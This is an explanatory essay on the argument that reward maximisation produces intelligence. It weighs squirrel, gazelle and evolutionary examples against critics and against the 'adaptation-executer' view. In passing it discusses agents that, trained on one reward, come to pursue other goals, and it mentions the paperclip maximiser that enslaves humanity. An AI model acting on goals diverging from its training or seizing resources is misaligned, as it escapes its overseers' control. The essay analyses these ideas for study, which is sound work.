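# Animal and evolutionary examples in the argument that reward produces intelligence

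## Reward, fitness and three meanings of "maximising"

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. The field developed alongside the psychology of animal learning, and animals still appear in arguments about where its methods lead. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that maximising reward in a rich environment produces the abilities people call intelligence, and it cites foraging animals and natural selection in support. Other writers see a warning in the same natural history. They point out that evolution favoured traits that left more descendants, but the animals it produced mostly want food, warmth, sex and company. Training on reward might likewise produce agents that want something other than reward.

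Both arguments can use the example of a squirrel that buries nuts in autumn and digs them up to eat in winter. What, if anything, is the squirrel maximising? Silver and colleagues propose satiation, or negative hunger. Richard Sutton, one of the four authors and a founder of reinforcement learning, gave a looser answer in *Richard Sutton* (2025), when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what the reward function of a general learning agent would be. He called it arbitrary, and said that for a squirrel "maybe the reward has to do with getting nuts", while for animals in general it is about avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure. An evolutionary biologist would more likely say that the squirrel is maximising its number of descendants.

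Reward and fitness are different quantities. A well-fed squirrel that never mates is satiated but leaves no descendants. Some of the disagreement is about facts that observing squirrels can settle, but much of it arises because people use "maximising" for at least three different claims.

### How reinforcement learning describes a squirrel

The formal set-up divides the world into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each step the agent receives an observation (for the squirrel, sights, smells and the state of its stomach) and picks an action, and the environment then produces the next observation. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its actions from what it has observed. A policy can be innate, learned or a mixture of the two.

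The agent also receives a reward at each step, a single number that its learning algorithm uses to change its behaviour. For a game-playing program, the designers choose the reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go program, got 0 on every move until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. If the framework fits squirrels at all, a squirrel's reward has to come from its own nervous system, for example from circuits that respond when it eats while hungry. This is the squirrel's internal reward, and evolution shaped how those circuits work. Silver and colleagues count an animal's body as part of its environment, so internal reward comes from inside the squirrel's body but outside the agent.

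An agent that maximised only its next reward would never bury a nut. The usual objective is therefore a sum over time that gives later rewards less weight:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the future counts. Take three steps, autumn, early winter and late winter, with invented numbers. A squirrel that eats its nut at once gets rewards of 5, 0 and 0, so G = 5 whatever γ is. A squirrel that buries the nut pays a small cost for digging, gets nothing in early winter, and then eats when it is very hungry: −1, 0 and 8. With γ = 0.9,

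G = −1 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 8) = 5.48,

and burying wins. With γ = 0.5 the last term shrinks to 0.25 × 8 = 2, G falls to 1, and eating wins easily. The nut and the winter are the same in both cases. So "the squirrel maximises reward" does not yet pick out any behaviour; one also has to say what earns reward and how steeply the future is discounted. Where chance plays a part (a jay may steal the nut), the objective is the expected value of G, its average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

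The squirrel does not need to calculate its total reward. A learning algorithm can adjust the policy so that choices that led to high totals become more likely. The hard part is credit assignment, working out which earlier decisions led to a reward. The late-winter meal depended on digging done months before, and the squirrel did many other things in between. One standard remedy is a value function, a learned prediction of the rewards still to come. In the interview with Patel, Sutton gives the example of chess, where capturing a piece raises the predicted chance of winning, and that rise reinforces the capture immediately.

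### Selection, fitness and two kinds of "why"

Squirrels vary and pass some of that variation on to their young, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common. This is natural selection, and it needs neither an agent nor a score. Fitness, or reproductive success, determines what persists in evolution, as reward does in a learning algorithm. *Behavior analysis and behavioral neuroscience* similarly treats natural selection and operant conditioning (learning from the consequences of one's actions) as two processes of selection, one working over the history of a species and the other within a single life. Fitness in evolution and reward in reinforcement learning can both be called the "selection criterion".

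Counting only an animal's own offspring leaves out the help it gives to relatives, who carry copies of its genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed inclusive fitness to account for that help. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* sets out his definition, which starts with an individual's number of adult offspring and removes the effects of its social environment. The definition then adds the individual's effects, harmful or beneficial, on the offspring numbers of others. Each effect is weighted by relatedness, r, which is 1 for an identical twin and 0 for a random member of the population. A full sister usually has r = 0.5. Suppose an alarm call reduces the caller's offspring by 0.2 on average and increases its full sister's by 0.6. The call changes the caller's inclusive fitness by −0.2 + (0.5 × 0.6) = +0.1, so selection can favour it. Hamilton's rule generalises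 this calculation to say that an act that reduces an individual's own offspring can spread when relatedness times the relative's gain exceeds the individual's loss.

Biologists often go further and treat organisms *as if* they were built to maximise inclusive fitness. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* calls this "an incredibly useful approximation". *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* makes the approximation conditional on additivity, which means roughly that the effects of separate social acts add up without altering one another. Fromhage and colleagues dispute even the approximation, arguing that inclusive fitness fails to predict how organisms behave. The dispute is about which quantity organisms look designed to maximise, not whether an animal such as a squirrel calculates its relatedness to its neighbours before it calls.

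That is because "Why does the squirrel bury nuts?" has two good answers. One is that squirrels which buried nuts left more descendants than squirrels which did not. The other describes how the animal works now, including the cues it responds to, the circuits that turn a nut in the paws into digging, and whatever it learned last year. Biologists call the first an ultimate explanation and the second a proximate one. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) traces the distinction to the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen split each kind in two, dividing proximate explanations into mechanism and individual development, and ultimate ones into evolutionary history and adaptive significance.

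The word "ultimate" has since lost support. The biologist David Haig complains that it conflates how a trait came about with what the trait is for, and *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig* finds this persuasive as a reading of Mayr's followers. *More on how and why*, by Kevin Laland and colleagues, welcomes Haig's suggestion to drop the term. Laland and colleagues still want to keep the distinction between proximate and ultimate explanations, and so do their opponents. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* reviews the dispute and finds that both sides agree the two kinds of explanation should not be confused.

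Mayr's example was a warbler that left his New Hampshire porch for the south on the night of 25 August. As *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* retells it, his ultimate explanation was that the bird's ancestors showed the same heritable behaviour and reproduced successfully. This explanation doesn't require the warbler to have reproduction, or anything else, as a goal, and Mayr thought the bird was following a genetic program. Warblers might still have goals, but that is a proximate question, and one has to study the bird to answer it.

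### Three claims in one word

When someone says that X maximises Y, they may mean any of the following.

1. An observer can describe X's behaviour as maximising Y. This is as-if maximisation, and X need not represent Y in any way.
2. Y was the selection criterion. Some process, evolution or learning, kept the variants or behaviours that scored well on Y, and X is the result.
3. Y is X's goal. X represents Y and steers towards it, and it changes its means when circumstances change.

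The squirrel can satisfy any one of the three senses of "maximising" without satisfying the other two. All three can also hold at once, and people switch between them because they often seem to hold together.

As-if maximisation is easy to show because, as Silver and colleagues note, one can encode any behaviour as the maximisation of a reward chosen to fit it. Suppose someone films a squirrel for a day and defines Y as 1 whenever the squirrel does exactly what the film shows and 0 otherwise. The squirrel maximises Y perfectly, although no process selected squirrels for matching the film and the squirrel doesn't know that the film exists. An as-if claim becomes informative when the observer fixes Y beforehand and Y then predicts behaviour that nobody has yet recorded.

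The squirrel might instead live in a suburban garden where a feeder holds food all winter, a cat patrols the lawn, and the owner empties the flowerpots every November. It would still bury nuts in the flowerpots. Its ancestors evolved to bury nuts because fitness was the selection criterion, but that is a claim about the past. In this garden, burying nuts wastes time and attracts the cat, so the behaviour does not maximise fitness. There is also no reason to think the squirrel cares how many descendants it has.

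For the remaining case, suppose the squirrel wants the seed in the feeder. It finds the pole greased, so it comes back along the washing line and drops in from above. This is good evidence of a goal, because the squirrel changes its route to reach the same outcome. But it is a poor maximiser, since it spills most of the seed and overlooks an easier way in by the fence. Getting seed from feeders was never the selection criterion either, because squirrels evolved long before feeders existed. Learning within the squirrel's own life may well have strengthened its feeder-raiding habits, but the criterion for that learning was the internal reward from eating. The feeder is a proxy that went along with that reward, and the squirrel came to seek it.

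An argument that moves from one of these claims to another needs evidence for the step, which is easy to miss in ordinary wording. Silver and colleagues write that the squirrel's behaviour "may be understood as maximising" satiation, which is as-if language. They also write of "the pursuit of one goal", which sounds like a claim about what the animal is trying to achieve. Biologists do something similar. *The inclusive fitness controversy* reports that Hamilton's successors regard inclusive fitness as the design objective, or goal, of social adaptation. No animal needs to have that goal, which belongs to the process of selection if it belongs to anything.

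The same ambiguity arises for a program trained by reinforcement learning. Its training selects for reward by design. An experimenter can often measure how close the trained policy comes to the highest reward available. Knowing that the policy was trained on reward is not enough to tell whether it represents reward and steers towards it, because that depends on how the policy works internally.

### Two hypotheses about reward

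Silver and colleagues warn against confusing their reward-is-enough hypothesis with Sutton's older reward hypothesis. Sutton's is a claim about what rewards can express. It holds that any goal or purpose can be well described as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. The reward-is-enough hypothesis holds that perception, memory, language and other abilities arise because they help an agent to get reward, and that a great many different rewards would produce them in a demanding environment.

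In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out when Sutton's claim is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories of observations and actions, and prove that a reward depending only on the latest experience can capture those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the classic conditions for rational choice under uncertainty: the preferences rank every pair of options, contain no cycles, do not change when both options are mixed with the same third one, and treat any outcome ranked between two others as equal to some gamble between those two. The fifth requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories only rescales the strength of preference between them, by a factor between 0 and 1, which serves as the discount factor for that step.

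A familiar goal such as "collect as much as possible while keeping average risk below a limit" can violate two of the classic conditions, so anyone who holds the reward hypothesis must either deny that the goal is coherent or accept that the hypothesis doesn't cover every goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the assumptions that the field should relax.

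The theorem establishes little about real squirrels. Bowling and colleagues separate the expression of a goal from the behaviour of whoever pursues it, so an animal that chooses inconsistently does not refute them. If an animal's preferences passed all five tests, an observer could describe them with a reward function, but would still have to find out whether any corresponding signal exists in the animal's brain.

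The reward-is-enough hypothesis could be true even if Sutton's reward hypothesis is false, and vice versa. Some goals might not be reducible to a single number, while pursuing those that are could still produce every ability associated with intelligence. It is also possible that every goal can be expressed as reward but that agents need very little intelligence to maximise it in most environments.

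## The argument that maximising reward produces general abilities

A squirrel that lives through the winter on buried nuts has to recognise good nuts, carry them, hide them and find them again. AI researchers have usually studied such abilities one at a time, each with its own objective: classifying labelled photographs for perception, parsing sentences for language, finding the equilibrium of a game for social intelligence. Silver and colleagues propose that one generic objective, maximising reward, is enough to produce them all. They support this by reasoning about examples, many of them animals, and by citing the record of programs such as AlphaZero, but they ran no experiment to test it.

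"Reward is Enough" models its argument on Go. Programmers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems, then struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero was trained only to maximise wins, and it learned to play new openings, balance influence against territory and play safe when ahead. The paper suggests that an environment richer than a Go board would produce a wider set of abilities, perhaps all of those associated with intelligence.

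### The argument in steps

In terms close to the authors' own, the argument runs as follows.

1. Intelligence is a flexible ability to achieve goals, and a total of rewards over time can represent a wide variety of goals.
2. The natural world is so complex that animals need sophisticated abilities to succeed in it, for example to survive. Future artificial agents will presumably face environments like that too.
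3. Maximising reward is the measure of success.
4. In such an environment, therefore, any behaviour that maximises reward must exhibit those abilities.
5. Many different rewards would call for similar abilities, because most of the difficulty lies in the environment.
6. So one can understand intelligence and its associated abilities "as subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent in its environment.
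7. An agent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to increase its total reward must ultimately produce every ability that its environment repeatedly demands.
8. A powerful enough learner in a rich enough environment could therefore become generally intelligent.

The first six steps make up the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which Silver and colleagues describe as "agnostic to the nature of the agent". These steps require only that the agent behave as if it were maximising reward, so a squirrel acting on fixed reflexes would satisfy the hypothesis as well as one that planned, if the reflexes brought in as much reward.

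The authors are more cautious about steps 7 and 8, which add a conjecture about agents that learn by trial and error. They do not guarantee how much experience such an agent would need, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

### The squirrel, the gazelle, the bat and the pebble collector

Silver and colleagues treat the squirrel's brain as the decision-maker and satiation as its reward. To keep hunger down, they reason, the brain must "presumably" have perception to pick out good nuts, knowledge of nuts, motor control to collect them, planning to choose hiding places, memory to find them again, and enough social intelligence to bluff about their location to prevent theft. Even handling a nut is demanding, because it depends on the squirrel's muscles and joints, the leaf or branch under the nut, the nut's size and shape, wind, snow, injury and age. The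 reward is simple, and the complexity comes from the squirrel's surroundings and body. Whether real squirrels store food as well as a reward maximiser would is a separate empirical question.

"Reward is enough" claims two advantages for explaining abilities as ways of maximising reward. The first is that it gives a reason for each ability. An animal can tell crocodiles from logs because crocodiles eat animals that can't. A theory of perception as accurate classification leaves out this reason, and also leaves out that mistaking a crocodile for a log is more dangerous when the animal is swimming than when it is walking. The second advantage is that if memory, planning and digging all exist to reduce hunger, nobody has to explain separately why they work together.

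"Reward Is Enough" uses the newborn gazelle as an example of an animal that needs innate knowledge. It may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about predators, so it needs some understanding of them at birth. The paper argues that a reward-maximising agent will contain such knowledge where the environment requires it, through evolution in animals and by design in machines. It also argues that innate knowledge is limited, because an agent has limited capacity and useful prior knowledge is hard to construct. An early human, for example, might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, face polar bears or lions, and build with ice or with mud. No brain could hold in advance everything that all these lives require, so most of it has to be learned.

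The gazelle is an odd example of reward producing an ability. Avoiding pain may be one of its internal rewards, which would explain why running away is useful to it. But the gazelle inherited this response from ancestors that escaped, rather than learning it by being hurt, so selection produced the ability.

Silver and colleagues suggest that different rewards in different environments may lead to different forms of intelligence, such as echolocation in bats, whale-song, and tool use in chimpanzees. The environments certainly differ, but it is less clear that the rewards do. All three animals might be reducing hunger, and differences in their bodies and surroundings could explain their different abilities. Silver and colleagues count the body as part of the environment, so this includes a bat's ears and voice.

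"Reward is enough" argues that a reward need not be carefully constructed to produce intelligence. It imagines an agent that gets +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To do this really well, the agent might have to classify pebbles, find its way to beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or build a corporation. Similarly, the squirrel would still need to perceive, move and manipulate things if it maximised survival time or reproductive success, or minimised pain.

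In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) wrote that the pebble collector is strikingly similar to the paperclip maximiser, a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent tasked with making paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. Both stories assume, without providing evidence, that a very capable agent maximising a trivial reward will develop very wide abilities. A real learner rewarded for collecting pebbles might instead walk up and down the nearest beach for ever.

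### Evolution as a case of reward maximisation

Silver and colleagues discuss evolution near the end of the paper, where they ask what besides reward maximisation could be enough for intelligence. They reject prediction and unsupervised learning because neither provides a principle for choosing actions, and learning from human examples because it cannot optimise for non-human goals in non-human environments. They fit natural selection into their own account instead. They write that, at an abstract level, it maximises fitness by means such as mutation and crossover (the mixing of two parents' genes). They measure fitness by individual reproductive success, which leaves out the help to relatives that inclusive fitness counts. They call reproductive success "one possible reward signal that has driven the emergence of natural intelligence". Designers of artificial intelligence can choose other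 goals and methods, and may get very different forms of intelligence.

The passage then offers a two-part explanation of the adult mind. Maximising fitness may explain the "initial configuration" of natural intelligence, such as a human baby's brain. Trial-and-error learning to maximise an internal, or "intrinsic", reward may explain how that brain develops an adult's sophisticated abilities "in the service of fitness maximisation". Here the passage cites earlier work by Singh and others on an evolutionary view of such rewards.

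A footnote in an earlier section makes the same distinction in general terms: the internal reward may differ from the design goal but be chosen to serve it. For a squirrel, the design goal would be fitness and the internal reward might be satiation. The opposing argument starts from this same gap between selection criterion and internal reward. "Reward is enough" treats the gap as harmless and does not consider what happens when pursuing the internal reward works against the design goal, as it might for a squirrel that risks being caught by a cat to reach a full feeder.

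Reproductive success also fits poorly with the paper's own definition of reward. A squirrel does not receive a count of its descendants at each step, and many of them may be born after it dies. Treating the whole population as the agent doesn't solve this, because a population receives no observations. Fitness and reward are both selection criteria, but that doesn't mean any animal learns from its fitness.

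*Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence*, a sympathetic commentary on the technology blog TechTalks, calls natural evolution proof that the hypothesis that maximising reward produces general abilities is scientifically valid, provided that survival counts as the ultimate reward. It adds that this proof is hard to use, because repeating the process would require simulating the Earth from about four billion years ago without knowing its initial state. Starting eight million years ago would shorten the simulation, but it would then have to begin with millions of interdependent species.

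The history of life proves that selection for reproductive success can produce intelligent animals. But that selection acted on lineages over a very long time, so this leaves open how much intelligence a single animal could acquire by learning to keep its hunger down.

### From perfect maximisers to real squirrels

Step 4 of the argument is about behaviour that maximises reward, and real animals fall short of that. Let V\* be the highest total reward available in some environment, and let V₀ be the highest total that any behaviour can reach without a certain ability, such as memory for hiding places. If V₀ is lower than V\*, then whatever achieves V\* must have the ability. An ordinary animal achieves a total V that is lower than V\*, so we can conclude that it has the ability only if V is greater than V₀.

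Suppose, using invented numbers, that a perfect forager could get 100 meals in a winter, and that the best forager without a memory could get 85 by sniffing and digging in likely places. A squirrel that gets 90 meals must then be using memory, but one that gets 80 may be using memory badly or may have none. Each ability has its own V₀, the best score possible without it, and the paper estimates none of them. It avoids this difficulty by describing a good agent as one that "performs well" at maximising reward, which is a weaker condition than the one its argument uses. The paper also accepts that an agent's machinery, such as its supply of neurons, limits what it can do, so the best behaviour possible for a squirrel-sized brain could lack an ability that an unlimited maximiser would have.

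Competition might close this gap. If squirrels without a memory starve in hard winters because better foragers have taken the food, the survivors must be doing better than V₀. This argument is reasonable, but it has to succeed separately for each ability, and it relies on selection between squirrels. The conjecture about learning might also close the gap, since an agent that keeps improving will eventually pass every threshold. But that could take longer than the few years an animal like a squirrel lives, and learners can also get stuck on a routine that no small change would improve. TechTalks mentions that developers of game-playing agents have sometimes had to redesign the reward to prevent this.

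Robustness to the choice of reward has a cost too. If satiation, survival and reproductive success would all give a squirrel perception, memory and motor control, then finding these abilities in a squirrel cannot tell anyone which of the three it was maximising. In terms of probability, evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio

P(abilities | satiation) / P(abilities | reproductive success),

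and robustness means that this ratio is close to 1. What the squirrel spends its abilities on is more informative. An agent surrounded by heaps of round pebbles probably has something to do with pebbles. But planning and memory as such leave the question where it was.

The point about rewards also applies to goals. A squirrel that wanted nuts and a squirrel that wanted descendants could have much the same abilities, whichever of the two they were selected for. If Silver and colleagues are right that abilities are robust to the choice of reward, their argument is compatible with other writers' warning from evolution that an agent could become highly capable through training on one thing while it pursued another.

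The paper is also inconsistent about what the reward is. For the squirrel, it is satiation in the text but consumption of food in the accompanying picture, and a full squirrel gains no satiation by eating more. In the discussion of general intelligence, an animal's overall reward is something "such as hunger or reproduction", and in the passage on evolution it is reproductive success. A squirrel that only minimised hunger would have little reason to court a mate or feed its young, and nursing would make it hungrier. The paper objects that a rival theory, on which the brain minimises surprise, may miss the social intelligence that mating requires, but the same objection applies to satiation.

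The natural remedy, as the evolution passage suggests, is to use fitness to explain what happens across generations and internal reward to explain what happens within a life. Each explanation then needs its own evidence. Fossils and comparisons between species are relevant to the first and experiments on learning to the second, but evidence for one does not establish the other.

### Three critics

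Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, denies that the examples support the hypothesis. The paper defines intelligence as achieving goals, measures success at goals by reward, and then explains intelligence as the result of maximising reward. He compares this to the candidate in Molière who explains that opium brings sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Abilities that fit the hypothesis also fit rival hypotheses. He borrows the example of the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. These are the roughly triangular spaces between the arches, and their decoration makes them look like the purpose of the design, although any building with such arches has them. An animal's ability might also be a by-product of something else. Reward only selects among variants that already exist, so a mouse in a cave does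 not learn to fly and use sonar, however much reward that would bring. Even the classic laboratory results relied on a lucky choice of task, because pigeons will peck a lit key in a dark box without any reward.

Roitblat is right that the argument is circular in its use of the word "intelligence". Sutton told the psychologist Stephen Hanson, in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), that a general ability to maximise reward makes an agent intelligent "almost by definition", and a definition cannot be evidence. The definition is also disputed. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares reward optimisation with five rivals and favours the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. But the claim that a squirrel needs memory to get through the winter is not circular, because it could turn out to be false. The mouse in the cave is less of a problem for the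 argument, since Silver and colleagues give their gazelle innate knowledge and name mutation as a source of variants. A reader's comment under Roitblat's article adds that survival and reproduction shaped the inherited learning mechanisms themselves. The objection about spandrels still stands, because answering it would require showing for each ability that animals get less reward without it, and the paper does this for none of its animals.

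Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution has a single objective, reproductive fitness, but deny that the organisms it produces have a single objective. Mammals seek food, water, company and sex, and reproduction itself does not directly reinforce their behaviour. Even salt intake involves taste receptors, signals from the gut and detectors in the blood. Pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, so they doubt that one signal could cover both. Some brain regions seem to value different goods on a common scale, but the relative values shift as the animal gets hungrier or thirstier. Combining goods in a weighted sum can also rule out a useful compromise. Suppose a squirrel can feed on an open lawn (10 for food, 0 for safety), in a thicket (0 and 10) or under a hedge (4 and 4). If food has weight *w* and safety 1 − *w*, the lawn scores 10*w*, the thicket 10(1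 − *w*) and the hedge 4. Either the lawn or the thicket always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the hedge, although a squirrel that needs some of each would go there.

The reply is that a single number need not be a weighted sum. If the reward is food multiplied by safety, the hedge scores 16 and the other two score 0. The reward can also depend on the state of the body, so food can earn more when the squirrel is hungry. Sutton answered in the AIhub interview that people who seem to have several goals are choosing between strategies for a single one, and that they manage the trade-offs every day. A strict priority, where no amount of food makes up for the slightest loss of safety, cannot be expressed this way. Vamplew and colleagues concede that evolution's one objective led to organisms with many internal rewards. This supports the version of the argument that starts from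 fitness, but not the version in which all the squirrel's abilities serve satiation.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues against the fitness version. Judged by biomass, he writes, the most successful organisms on Earth are plants, with bacteria a distant second, and higher primates went from having litters to having single babies or twins. Most genetic variation makes no difference to fitness. He sees evolution as undirected exploration of traits and resources, a process that needs reproduction but does not have it as an objective. He also argues from perception. Senses take resources to maintain, so some lineages lose them. A web-building spider sees poorly but is extremely sensitive to vibration, and humans cannot see the ultraviolet light that birds can. Any explanation of these trade-offs has to be specific to the animal and its problem, and in his view that brings back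 the specialised objectives that the reward argument was meant to replace. He is equally sceptical about social intelligence. Capuchin monkeys give false alarm calls to get food, and he doubts that anyone could measure the caller's gain and the harm to the group on a single scale.

Much of this criticism is mistaken. Fitness compares variants within a population, so biomass does not measure it, and a mother who raises one infant to adulthood does better than one who loses a litter of six. A spider that saves energy on eyes it would rarely use is behaving as a maximiser should. The capuchin's reward, if it has one, belongs to the individual, so harm to the group matters only as far as it affects the caller. The example of plants is harder to dismiss. Selection for reproductive success has acted on the oak's ancestors for as long as on the squirrel's, yet only the squirrel has a brain. Silver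 and colleagues could reply that oak and squirrel live in different environments, since the body counts as part of the environment. This reply is consistent, but it attributes nearly all of the difference to the body and its surroundings rather than to the reward. It also leaves open why so few lineages evolved bodies for which general intelligence is useful.

### What Silver and Sutton have said since

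Sutton narrowed the claim within months. When Hanson asked why the paper didn't account for the internal models that agents build, Sutton answered, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." On this view, reward specifies what an agent has to achieve, and the need to achieve it leads the agent to build a model. Hanson also doubted that something as simple as reward could explain why people write or dance. Sutton replied that evolution is "all about reproduction" and still produced every kind of organism.

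Hanson also brought up an awkward finding from the 1970s. A researcher put a bowl of free food at the back of a cage where animals had learned to press a lever for food. As Hanson tells it in the AIhub interview, the animals ignored the bowl and kept pressing. When the lever wasn't working, they ate some of the free food, then went straight back to try the lever again. If food were their only reward, the pressing would be wasted effort. Sutton said that "we don't know what our rewards are" and that they probably include coming to understand the world. He may well be right, but an unidentified reward can explain almost any behaviour, as Roitblat complained.

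*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is mainly about building intelligence. It argues that AI systems should learn chiefly from their own interactions with the world, whereas large language models have learned chiefly from human text. Its model is the animal, which lives in one stream of actions and observations that continues for years, acting through its muscles and perceiving through its senses. Hunger, pleasure and pain appear in a long list of "grounded" signals, which arise from the environment itself, alongside profit, exam results and energy consumption. The paper restates the old hypothesis more cautiously, saying "there is an argument" that a single such signal, optimised very effectively, may be sufficient for broadly capable intelligence.

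Silver and Sutton also admit that it seems people could not steer an agent that pursues one fixed signal, and they sketch a scheme with two levels. For example, a user asks to get fitter, a reward function combines signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps, and the agent learns from the result. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the reward function. A footnote describes the user's feedback as the overall objective, which the agent maximises by constructing and optimising an internal reward. This has the same structure as the 2021 passage on evolution, with user feedback in place of evolutionary fitness. But selection needs generations to alter an internal reward that has stopped serving fitness, whereas Silver and Sutton expect feedback to reveal and correct misalignment while the agent is still learning.

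Sutton has increasingly emphasised learning within a single life. In a June 2025 lecture, reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he said that data from interacting with the world is "the way both people and animals learn". In the interview with Patel that September, he described intelligence as changing actions to increase the rewards in a stream of experience. He thought that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language "a small veneer on the surface". He denied that animals learn from examples of correct behaviour ("Squirrels don't go to school") or that imitation is one of their basic learning processes. Patel raised the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this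 a small thing on top of trial-and-error learning and prediction.

The 2021 paper had listed imitation as an important ability of humans and animals. The two statements are compatible if imitation is something that reward maximisers come to do rather than a basic mechanism by which they learn. Innate knowledge is harder to reconcile with the argument. Silver and Sutton write that a dog "learns entirely from experience", which may be true of everything the dog learns, but the newborn gazelle's flight from the lion came from natural selection, not from the gazelle's own experience. Natural selection also produced the learning systems of dogs and squirrels, so the success of these animals cannot show which abilities reward would produce in a learner that started without such systems.

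## The argument that evolved creatures do not pursue fitness

Silver and colleagues describe the mind as serving fitness, and some biologists have gone further. Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the variety of social systems within a species expresses one underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible. Austin Hughes held that any biological explanation of widespread behaviour must appeal to what the behaviour does for inclusive fitness now. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides were among the founders of evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a collection of evolved mechanisms. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), they quote Dunbar and Hughes as examples of a mistake. In a much-repeated sentence from *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), they write that individual organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers".

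### Organisms as adaptation-executers

Tooby and Cosmides define an adaptation as an inherited design that spread because, under recurring conditions, it passed on its own genetic basis better than rival designs did. Conception fixes an animal's genes, so nothing the animal meets afterwards can influence the selection that shaped them. Ongoing selection will change the designs of later generations. Tooby and Cosmides therefore write that the explanation of the animal's own design "lies completely in the past, starting one generation ago".

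Most animals do behave in ways that help them reproduce. On this account, they do so because their environment still resembles that of their ancestors in the respects that their inherited mechanisms depend on. If the environment changes in one of those respects, the mechanism keeps running but may no longer help the animal reproduce.

Such a mechanism can be flexible. Tooby and Cosmides imagine kangaroo rats for which shrikes are more dangerous under a cloudless full moon than under a new moon, but only in the weeks after the winter solstice and only for animals that range as adult males do. If that pattern lasted long enough, selection could produce a response that depends on all of these conditions. They use "ancestral environment" to mean the sum of such regularities, weighted by how often they occurred and how much they affected fitness, rather than a particular place or period.

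An adaptation-executer can also have goals, as the squirrel raiding the feeder does. Tooby and Cosmides accept that some mental mechanisms seek goals, but they reject the inference that because selection favours fitness, the animal must be striving for it.

The idea of an animal maximising "its" fitness has a further difficulty. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, points out that Darwinian fitness is the reproductive success expected from a design, not the number of offspring an individual happens to produce. A squirrel with an excellent memory may die in a lightning strike while its forgetful neighbour raises two litters, but this is not evidence about which memory is better designed. Tooby and Cosmides add that the genes in one body do not all benefit from the same things, so no single quantity is best for all of them. Mitochondrial genes, for example, gain nothing from sons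 because they normally pass only through mothers.

Some critics think the contrast between executing adaptations and maximising fitness is confused. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, maximised its chances of winning by executing instructions, and they think organisms likewise maximise *expected* fitness by executing adaptations. The expectations were built in by their ancestors' circumstances and are sometimes wrong. But Deep Blue scored positions by how good they were and used the scores to choose its moves. If nothing in the squirrel scores its options by the descendants they would produce, then it only behaves as if it were maximising expected fitness, though biologists may still find that description useful.

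### Cases where the proxy and fitness come apart

Tooby and Cosmides's own example is incest avoidance. Humans appear to have a mechanism, named after the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck, by which close contact in early childhood serves as a sign of kinship and reduces later sexual interest. This sign was reliable for most of human history because children who grew up together were often siblings. Israeli kibbutzim, however, raised unrelated boys and girls together in small groups from a very early age. As adults they showed little sexual interest in one another, although they were available as partners. A researcher who assumed that people maximise fitness would look for a hidden advantage, perhaps that strangers are easier to deceive and so make better mates. Tooby and Cosmides observe that one can always construct such a story, and that the mechanism explains the avoidance whether or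 not avoiding one another has any advantage now.

In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The females are large, brown and shiny, with dimpled wing covers, and the bottles were also brown and shiny, with small bumps in the glass. Even when ants were biting them, the males stayed on the bottles until the researchers pulled them off. Sea turtle hatchlings make a similar mistake. They usually leave the nest at night and crawl towards the brighter, lower horizon, which on a dark beach is over the sea. Where street lamps or hotels light the land behind the beach, hatchlings crawl inland instead, and many die from dehydration, predators or traffic.

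These animals follow a proxy even when doing so reduces their fitness, but neither case shows what the animal wants. A male beetle that wanted descendants would also mount a bottle if he mistook it for a female. The turtle may have no goal at all, only a tendency to turn towards light. Distinguishing a goal other than fitness from a false belief requires a creature that understands the consequences of its actions and acts anyway.

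People are the obvious example of creatures that pursue a proxy for fitness as a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who made Tooby and Cosmides's phrase familiar in that field, uses the taste for sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago both were scarce, and ancestors who liked them ate better and left more children. Taste buds are connected to circuits that make a person want more of what they have just eaten, and these circuits have stayed much the same while the food has changed. People now make and carry out plans to get chocolate, even where calories are so plentiful that the extra ones do harm. So eating sugar and fat, which was a proxy for fitness, is a goal in the full sense. Yudkowsky claims that nobody who was deliberately maximising their genetic fitness would ever eat a cookie unless they were starving. This is surely too strong, since eating one cookie would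 barely affect how many descendants a person has, and offending a host by refusing one might affect it more.

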